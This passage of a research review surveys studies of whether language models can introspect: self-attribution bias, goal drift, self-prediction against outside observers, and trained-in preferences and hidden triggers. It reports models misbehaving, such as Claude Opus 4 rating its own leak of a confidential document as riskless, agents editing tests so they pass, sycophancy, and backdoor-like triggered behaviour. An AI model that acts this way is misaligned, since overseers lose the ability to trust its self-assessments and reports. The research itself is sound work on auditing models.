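| Only an instruction to choose secretly | Answers that varied across the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was number 8 | Number 8, with about 99.9 per cent of the probability |
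| An option that sampling had picked from the model's own scores | That option, in about 99 per cent of cases |

The models reported a choice supplied by the researcher at least as reliably as one sampled from their own scores, and in both cases the answer was in the text. Without a choice in the context, repeated questions in the same game could get 3, then 7, then 1, much like the drift that Luo and colleagues had interpreted as a changing belief. Adding a choice to the context almost eliminated the drift. Models also justified whichever option appeared in the history, and if the prompt had supplied a reason, they repeated it.

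In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version of the choice-blindness experiments on fifteen models. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better reply in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told it had preferred that reply.

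The test was easier for the models than for people, because the models' original choices and reasons were still in the context, whereas Johansson and colleagues' participants were holding the wrong photograph. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given a choice but no reasons. Blindness showed a statistically significant increase in only four of the fifteen models. The paper's abstract reports a surge from near zero to over 50 per cent, which describes DeepSeek-R1, where the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models rejected nearly every false claim in both versions of the test.

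Wu concludes that the models detect swaps by shallow text matching and not by monitoring themselves. The experiment cannot really distinguish the two, because even the bare choice remained in the context for the model to read. Accepting a false claim about its choice also doesn't show that a model failed to notice the swap. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time, so some of those that accepted a false claim may also have been going along with the user.

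In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers edited models' reasoning to include a reason for leaving something out, then asked the models to explain the omission. Some explanations cited the planted reason, such as "health concerns mentioned in my prior reasoning" for leaving out Coca-Cola. Others made up a different reason, such as that Coca-Cola was not an influential enough brand. The explanations that cited the planted reason identified the cause correctly but wrongly treated the reasoning as the model's own.

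Attribution can also affect how readily a model changes an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it reconsider, in some cases with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed 13.1 per cent of its answers when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When they told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model, the rates did not differ significantly (33.2 per cent with the answer visible, 31.3 per cent with it hidden).

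This is an odd way to weigh evidence, because another model's answer could give Gemma new information about the city, while its own answer adds nothing it couldn't work out again. In an easier task, in which Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time and its real answer only 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was checking the answer against the question and not simply copying it. But it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

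A later study found that models' judgments depend more on where something appears in a conversation than on who is said to have written it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code changes and other actions. The models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. When a user presented the code, stating who had written it usually moved the average rating by less than half a point. These findings don't strictly contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues, who measured whether a model would change a factual answer.

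The bias was usually strongest for text the model had written itself. In one coding test, ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly when the code was in the user's turn, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when models rated their own code in their own turns, but stayed at 0.99 when the code in those turns came from another model. Repeated errors can't explain the drop, because a model that repeated its coding error when judging the code would also do so when the same code was in the user's turn.

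If activations hold no record of authorship, real authorship can have an effect only through the text. Khullar and colleagues think the models somehow recognise their own answers, and a close match with the models' own predictions could be the cue. The bias also appeared when the software had removed the reasoning behind the code, which should have weakened that match. The coding agent's judgement of the edit could therefore depend on whether the developer asks in the same conversation or pastes the edit into a new one.

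### One goal in the weights, another in the transcript

In these studies the planted text contained a word, a choice, a reason or an answer. A similar test for goals would use a transcript that conflicts with the model's training. Researchers could train the coding agent towards a goal G, keeping its changes as small as possible. They would then write a transcript in which the agent rewrites whole files to pursue a different goal H, making the code run as fast as possible, and ask the agent about its goal.

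If the agent answers H, it has relied on the transcript, as any outside reader would. This is not always a mistake, because "What were you trying to do here?" is a question about the episode, and H describes the episode well. The researchers would do better to ask what the agent generally aims for, or what it will do next.

Even then, H might be the right answer, because reading the transcript could change what the agent does. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock market, with goals set by their prompts. Newer models consistently kept to their goals in the original version, but often drifted when other material in the context pushed them towards a different goal. If the coding agent would now prioritize faster code over everything else, then H is an accurate report of its current aim. The researchers should therefore also let it continue working and see which goal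 it pursues.

If the agent answers G despite the transcript, something from its training must have affected the report. To measure this, the researchers would need a version of the agent without the training towards G, and a conversation without the transcript:

effect of training = P(says G | trained, transcript) − P(says G | untrained, transcript)

effect of transcript = P(says H | trained, transcript) − P(says H | trained, no transcript)

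Both effects could be large at once, for example if the agent mentions both goals. The agent might also say that it did not write those turns, which would show that it had detected a mismatch, though perhaps only in style or formatting.

Even a large effect of training would not show that the agent had examined the goal that guides its behaviour. The same training may have taught it to say that it prefers small changes, just as models learn to call themselves transformers. It could then keep saying so after further training had removed the habit of making small changes. Leaving statements about G out of the training examples would help, but the agent might still learn the description along with the behaviour.

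A further test is whether the choices and the reports depend on the same parts of the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, without training them to describe those preferences. A model with 32 billion parameters began to report its preferences accurately only after it had become good at the choices. The researchers then disabled the weights added in training, one layer after another. This affected the later version of the model, whose reports were accurate, five or six layers earlier than a version whose reports were still inaccurate. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference accurately only once training has moved its representation to the right layers. If reports of G depended on the representation that guides the agent's choices, a learned phrase would be a less likely explanation.

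No published study seems to run the whole design. The closest is *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which asked agents to state their goal after they had managed a simulated portfolio. The agents' original goal, such as reducing the emissions of their investments, came from the prompt, not from training. The test also exposed them to a competing goal, such as making a profit. In one version of the test, agents that no longer stated the original goal almost always described a mixture of the two, and only GPT-4o mini ever gave the competing goal alone. Since both goals had appeared in the context, a reader of the transcript could have described the same mixture.

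Other researchers have asked models about trained-in goals without showing them a conflicting transcript. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models with harmful fine-tuning named aims such as "World Domination" when asked directly about their goals. The missing experiment is to ask these models the same questions after a transcript in which they appeared to have been helpful all along.

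## Does a model know itself better than an outside observer does?

To measure how much a model knows about itself that an outsider does not, researchers can subtract the observer baseline from the model's own score on the same questions:

margin = model's accuracy about itself − observer's accuracy about the model

How much better a model predicts its own behaviour than an observer does depends on the observer as much as on the model. Suppose a company gives the coding agent 200 tasks, each with a failing test, and records whether it edits the test or the function. In separate conversations, the company asks the agent what it would do in each task, and the agent is right about 156 of them, or 78 per cent. The company then asks four observers to predict what the agent would do in the same tasks.

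| What the observer has | Observer's accuracy | Agent's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tasks | 60% | 18 points |
| The tasks and 50 transcripts of the agent's earlier work | 68% | 10 points |
| Training on 10,000 of the agent's earlier decisions | 74% | 4 points |
| The same training, and almost the same weights as the agent | 77% | 1 point |

The agent's answers never change, but its margin over the observers falls from 18 points to 1. The transcripts reveal patterns, such as the agent editing tests more often when a release is near, and training reveals more of them. The last observer hardly needs transcripts or training, because it would usually do the same thing as the agent.

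Detecting a small margin also takes many questions. The 4-point margin amounts to eight tasks. If the agent alone was right on 24 tasks and the observer alone on 16, a split at least that uneven would happen about 27 per cent of the time even if the two were equally accurate.

### Predicting answers the model has not given

Binder and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about a property of an answer it had not given. One prompt listed Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model had to name the second letter of the country it would have added next. If it would have added "Togo", the right answer was "o". Other questions asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would have picked the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

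Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples. On six datasets kept out of training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. If one model were simply the better predictor, it would have been more accurate than the other at predicting both models. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

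More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. The self-trained models also estimated the probabilities of their own answers more accurately, although their training examples included only the most likely answer. On one task, training a model on itself cut the average error in these estimates from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3.

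Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

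Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation could explain these results. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might compute the word "Fuji" and its later layers might extract the "u". GPT-4o cannot do the first step for Llama because it does not have Llama's weights. Fine-tuning that changes the model's answers would also change the simulated answers. The simulation also produces scores for the possible answers, which the model could use to estimate how likely each one was.

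The same mechanism would explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can simulate one word in a single pass through its layers, but probably not a whole review. The trained models also showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

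Models had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", a question that matters more to an auditor. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent, both above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks on which models did have an advantage have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know, for example, the second letter of a model's answer can run the model and look.

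### Every model resembles itself

A positive margin may also arise because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Its answers should therefore fit its own behaviour best, even without special access to that behaviour. To test this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with near-copies of themselves. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and did not fine-tune them.

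Their first experiment was about grammar. Take the sentences "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's direct preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it gives them:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other:

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

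They averaged this over both orders of the sentences. The first measure gives the model's actual preference, so the second can be checked against it. If model A introspects, its ΔMeta should correlate better with its own ΔDirect than with model B's, however similar B is. The most similar pairs were versions of the model OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

The models judged the sentences well, so they apparently understood the question. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the answers correlated about as well with the probabilities of near-copies. The correlation was significantly lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, and the difference was 0.03. After Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no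 better than they matched another model's.

The result was the same when models had to choose the next word in a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct next word. This ruled out one possible explanation for the null result, that models agree on easy questions because they all answer correctly.

The two studies are compatible. A model trained on its own behaviour can predict its own short answers better than a quite different model trained on the same behaviour can, but nobody has shown that it would beat a near-copy of itself. However, Song and colleagues did not train their models to report anything, and their cleanest comparison covers only OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They accept that larger commercial models might do better.

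An experiment could combine the two by training a near-copy of Llama to predict Llama. If Llama's advantage comes from self-simulation, the copy should do almost as well, because it would be simulating nearly the same computation. Llama's knowledge of itself would then be privileged relative to GPT-4o but not relative to the copy. Outside auditors rarely have such a copy of the model they are examining, so they could still learn something by asking the model itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets the evidence similarly, saying that models represent themselves better than other models can because they use their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

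Cross-training experiments from 2026 have mostly found that models have no advantage in describing their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models showed an advantage on their own behaviour in one task. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was describing itself.

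Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a positive result without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of a reply, up to the tenth
- forecasting which side of an ethical dilemma the model will take after reasoning about it
- identifying which of five similar questions produced a given reply
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word

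Across the tasks, models scored higher on questions about themselves than other models did on average (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's forecasts for the dilemmas also matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate choices did. But an average observer is easier to beat than the best one, and Naphade and colleagues did not control for resemblance between models. The clue game also separates models poorly, since nearly all scored above 90 per cent.

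### Do a model's explanations help others predict it?

An observer can also use the model's own account as evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Another model, the predictor, then had to say how the first would judge a second case that differed in at most two details. It made this prediction once with the explanation and once without. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

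NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, about 10 points out of a possible 29, for an NSG of 35.6 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. These explanations clearly contain useful information, though the planted-hint experiments alone might suggest otherwise. An explanation can omit a planted cause and still contain a good deal of information about how the model judges other cases.

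Mayne and colleagues tested whether the information was privileged by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

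In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictors' accuracy more than substitute explanations did. This includes Gemma, whose models have no separate reasoning that they could have reread. But the substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, and the model's own explanations raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point to just over one point more.

Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that the answer would change when it did not. Explanations roughly halved this error in the weaker predictors. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

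The remaining advantage can be explained with little introspection. A model that treats chest pain as the best sign of heart disease may say so in its explanation and judge the next patient the same way, without observing how it reached either judgement. Another model's explanation would more often give a different view. Mayne and colleagues did not include near-copies of the model, which might have shared its views.

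Some explanations also mislead, which the averages don't show. In roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Across the moral dilemmas, predictions were less accurate with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than with no explanation.

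### Knowing whether an answer will be right

A model might have private information about its own knowledge even if it has none about its reasons. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations for the question or another model's. On full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

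This tie could hide private knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. They agreed on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so an observer that could perfectly predict its own correctness would also predict the target's about 80 per cent of the time, even with no information about the target. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage, which closed about 5 per cent of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. On mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

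The difference between factual recall and arithmetic makes sense if whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model's training, while the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum. Selecting cases where the two models disagree puts the rival model at a disadvantage, because any sign that the rival will succeed now coincides with the other model's failure. But that disadvantage exists only if the rival's activations carry private information about the rival itself, which would also support the conclusion that models have such information. The probes show only that the information is present, and a model might never use it in a report.

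Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use such information, without asking them to describe it, so a model could not do well by repeating stock phrases about uncertainty. In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model sees hard questions and must either answer each one or pass it to the teammate, whose record it has seen. A model that can tell when it is unsure should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test.

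Models might also delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length and similar features, and for some models also for their own estimates of how many educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's earlier success and its decision to answer was positive for many of the 17 models, but never above 0.3. The correlation between that decision and the uncertainty in the model's earlier predictions reached nearly 0.5. These figures suggest that models act on some internal signal of confidence, though weakly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

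Visible cues often had as much influence as the signal, and models misused them. Several models delegated a larger share of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to explain its decisions, its explanations often contradicted one another, so here too a model's account of its choices can fail to match them.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again without its earlier answer, learns that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To do that reliably, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers when told they had been wrong and when told the answer had been "lost in transmission". Many changed more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase.

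The models could have done this by picking at random or choosing something implausible. An earlier report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it chose its original second choice 73 per cent of the time, which fits neither strategy. In the later and larger study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed a pattern on both sets of questions that none of the alternative strategies could explain. Self-simulation would explain it, and this time the models had no special training.

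### Adding the missing observer

In August 2026, critics complained that research on machine introspection had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's most important control, the comparison with outside observers. This is true of much of the work on concept injection, in which researchers add an activation pattern for a concept and see whether the model reports it. An observer matters less in these experiments as long as the text contains no clue to the concept, because a reader could then only guess. An observer would still be worth including to catch clues the researchers had overlooked.

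The prediction studies have compared models with outside observers since 2024, so the complaint does not apply to them. It applies partly to Ackerman's games, which control statistically for what an observer could see but do not include an observer.

Another design uses observers who cannot see the model's report. In *Probing LLM Introspection and Internal Signals in Historical Role-Play*, Smodiš and Gross propose a ten-turn game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna in 1936. The narrating model offers four actions per turn and privately records which motive, such as personal resentment or political pressure, each action points towards and how strongly. Other models and a copy of the narrator then infer the motives from the visible history alone.

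Smodiš and Gross expect the copy to agree best with the narrator, but have not yet reported results. They warn that such agreement would not be evidence of introspection, because nobody has verified the narrator's own labels. The copy might also share the narrator's labelling habits. It would be more useful to find that the narrator's labels predict how the game continues better than the copy's labels do.

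Blandfort and Pawar (2026) published the broadest comparison so far, *Strangers to Themselves*, a month after the complaint. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. For each situation in an evaluation, they measured how often a model misbehaved or succeeded and had various predictors estimate that rate. The table shows the average correlation between the estimated and measured rates.

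| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | An outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

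More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model did. The 0.35 is partly due to averaging, since the mean of several models' answers contains less noise than one answer. But even in a comparison of single models, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better, on average, than they fitted the behaviour of other models.

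Self-knowledge is hard to detect where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation in a test of ability was specific to the model, compared with up to 97 per cent in two tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. In those two tests, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But the average of other models' answers about themselves did better still in one test and about equally well in the other. The predictors saw only the opening of each task, so some failures may be due to the difficulty of forecasting a long series of actions.

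The word "you" did have one reliable effect, which was to lower models' estimates for their own harmful behaviour to 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general.

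## Can a model state trained-in goals that no transcript shows?

The habits that Blandfort and Pawar measured came from ordinary training, so nobody knew in advance what an accurate self-description would be. Researchers can choose the right answer themselves by fine-tuning a model on examples that all follow one preference but never name it. They then open a new conversation and ask the model what it prefers. That conversation contains no examples or other behaviour from which to infer the preference, so whatever the model knows about it must come from its weights.

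A company could train the coding agent to prefer small changes in this way, using thousands of small repairs with no mention of their size, and then ask about the preference in an empty session. The wording of the question could still hint at the answer, so the company should also ask the same question of the agent from before fine-tuning, or of a copy trained to rewrite whole files.

### Habits and goals that models can name

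*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study attitudes to risk. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take a sure $50 or an even chance of $100. They trained one set of models to always pick the riskier option and another to always pick the safer one. The answers were single letters, and the researchers tried to keep words such as "risk" and "safe" out of the questions. When later asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, a risk-seeking model said "bold" 54 per cent of the time, "aggressive" 23 per cent and "reckless" 20 per cent. A risk-averse model always said "cautious", while GPT-4o without fine-tuning most often said "balanced".

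Another question was simply what attitude the model had when choosing between two options. The risk-seeking models said "bold" 52 per cent of the time and "decisive" 39 per cent, while the original GPT-4o said "bold" 3 per cent of the time and "decisive" 56 per cent. "Bold" therefore reflects the training, while "decisive" is mostly a response to the question.

Betley and colleagues gave models something more like a goal by training GPT-4o on a game called Make Me Say. One player steers the conversation to get the other to say a secret word, such as "bark", without saying it first. The training games were ones the first player had won, each cut off just before the other player said the word, so "bark" never appeared. In new conversations, the models identified the word with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They also rated a user's saying "bark" as closer to their goals than a user's never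 saying it, which suggests they weren't naming the word simply because they had been trained on talk of trees. They were less accurate at recognising a description of their goal or the rules of their game, though still better than the original GPT-4o.

### Whose habit is it, and when does it apply?

Training on risky choices also changed what the models said about other people. When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the models tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly than they described themselves that way. Adding examples of six other people making GPT-4o's usual choices almost eliminated this effect, even for people who were not in the examples.

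The models could also learn one secret word for themselves and another for a character called Quanta-Lingua. When asked which of the two was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given word, they assigned the right answer an average probability of 82 per cent. They did worse when one option was a tempting made-up name, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". Against such a name, they assigned 40 per cent to Quanta-Lingua when it was the right answer, but only 18 per cent to themselves when they were. Betley and colleagues suspect that models' preconceptions about themselves interfere.

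In another experiment, the secret word depended on a trigger in the user's message, such as the first digits of a made-up region code. These models gave 95 per cent of the probability to a statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. But models trained on similar conversations, in which the code had no connection with the word, gave the same statement 75 per cent. If these were the rates of "yes" answers, a "yes" would multiply an auditor's odds that a trigger exists by only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3. A "no" would be more informative, dividing the odds by 0.25/0.05, or 5.

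The models could not say which code went with which word. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to get from A to B often cannot get from B to A. Even awareness that a trigger exists may be fragile. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on a similar task. It learned the triggered behaviour but reported the trigger less accurately than the original model did. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) report that models with narrow triggers tend to describe themselves in stock terms as helpful and harmless. They train an extra component to make the models disclose the triggered behaviour.

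### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report preferences that are less familiar than risk-taking and that nobody would guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly named after well-known characters, and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. Morris and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to people's choices of homes. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights.

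Most people would guess that buyers like high ceilings, but Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was as likely to be −70 as 70. Someone who relied on common sense would get the direction right about half the time, and over 500 weights their guesses should have a correlation of about zero with the planted weights. A fine-tuned model may keep some of its original preferences, which someone could predict from common sense, so the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models actually used.

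To find those weights, the researchers had each fine-tuned model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a formula to the results:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ ŵᵢ(xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ)))

Here each *x* is an option's value for one attribute, on a common scale. The estimates *ŵ* had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute without stating a choice, so they could not infer the weights from choices in the transcript. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29 per cent (0.54²) of the variation in its weights, which is far better than guessing but not enough to trust its report on any one attribute.

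Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on reports for all 100 characters also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, whose choices the models had never seen, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But nobody had planted random weights for the new characters, so the models could have used common sense for both the choices and the reports. The training may only have taught them to express common-sense preferences on a scale from −100 to 100.

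The researchers recovered the planted weights well from 50 choices per character, without using the models' reports. An auditor who can stage the relevant choices therefore gains little from reports this inaccurate. This objection limits the reports' usefulness but does not explain how the models produced them, since the models had no record of their choices to analyse. It also applies to any study that checks reports against behaviour, because checking a report requires another way to find the truth. Reports would be more valuable for preferences that appear only in situations that are rare or dangerous to stage.

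It is also unclear whether these preferences were the model's own. A model could learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings as a fact about a character, just as it learned that he murders Duncan. But the researchers have since found similar results with models that choose for themselves.

### Accurate choices come before accurate reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau, uses the same task to examine the computation behind the reports. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They measured two correlations:

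decision performance = corr(planted weights, weights estimated from choices)

report accuracy = corr(weights estimated from choices, reported weights)

All five models eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest also began to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even had a negative correlation with their choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In a further run with the largest model, the two abilities developed at different times:

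| Training steps | Decision performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

None of the training examples asked for a report. The model's decisions had little room to improve after step 1,000, so slightly better choices can hardly explain the large gain in its reports.

The two versions also stored the preferences at different depths. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers, starting from either end. The layer at which the adapter had lost half its effect was five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports. They suspect that the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available at an early enough layer.

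If so, forcing preferences into earlier layers should make reports more accurate. The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported its preferences badly when they trained all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, while decision performance still reached at least 0.75. To check whether training fewer weights explained the improvement, they also trained only the later layers, and report accuracy was zero or negative. This is stronger evidence than the comparison over time because the researchers controlled which layers were trained.

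The delay may depend on how the model has to answer. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before reporting, even early versions gave comparatively accurate reports, though they tried this on only one training run. Perhaps the model could work through example choices in its reasoning and then describe them, which would combine self-simulation with reading its own text. The delay also did not appear in Gemma 4, where the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed inaccurate. But a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model with accurate reports stored the preferences in earlier layers than one with inaccurate reports.

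### Do choices and reports use the same components?

A model could choose and report accurately while using separate parts of itself for each task. To measure the overlap, Atkinson and colleagues trained small additional adapters, each for one new character, on top of the 1,000-step and 3,000-step versions. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. They then turned each adapter up gradually from nothing to full strength and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's predictions. This produced a list of scores for choices, *d*, and another for reports, *r*. The similarity of the lists is

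similarity = Σᵢ dᵢrᵢ / (‖*d*‖ ‖*r*‖)

Here is an invented example with four components and two models that make the same choices:

| Component | Score for choices, both models | Score for reports, model A | Score for reports, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each list has a length of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Model A's similarity is (3 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.36, because component 2 matters for both tasks. Model B's is 0, because its choices and reports have no components in common. The calculation doesn't use the content of the reports, so it would work even if they were unreadable.

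Similarity averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the accurate models, but layer 49 did in the inaccurate ones. These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

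The scores of the two groups overlap, so the measure cannot reliably classify a single model. Also, all the accurate models were built on the 3,000-step version and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, so the measure may partly reflect which version a model came from. A comparison of 100 characters within the 1,000-step version avoids this problem, but it found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and report accuracy, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Atkinson and colleagues also note that a model with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right without depending on the process they describe.

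### Live readout, stored knowledge or a general shift

Suppose the coding agent has learned to make small changes and says so in an empty session. It might be reading out the preference that guides its edits, or the training might have stored a separate description of the agent as someone who prefers small changes. The training might also have pushed everything the agent writes towards the idea of smallness, including its choices and its answers about itself. These readings predict different results if the company trains the habit away or asks about somebody else:

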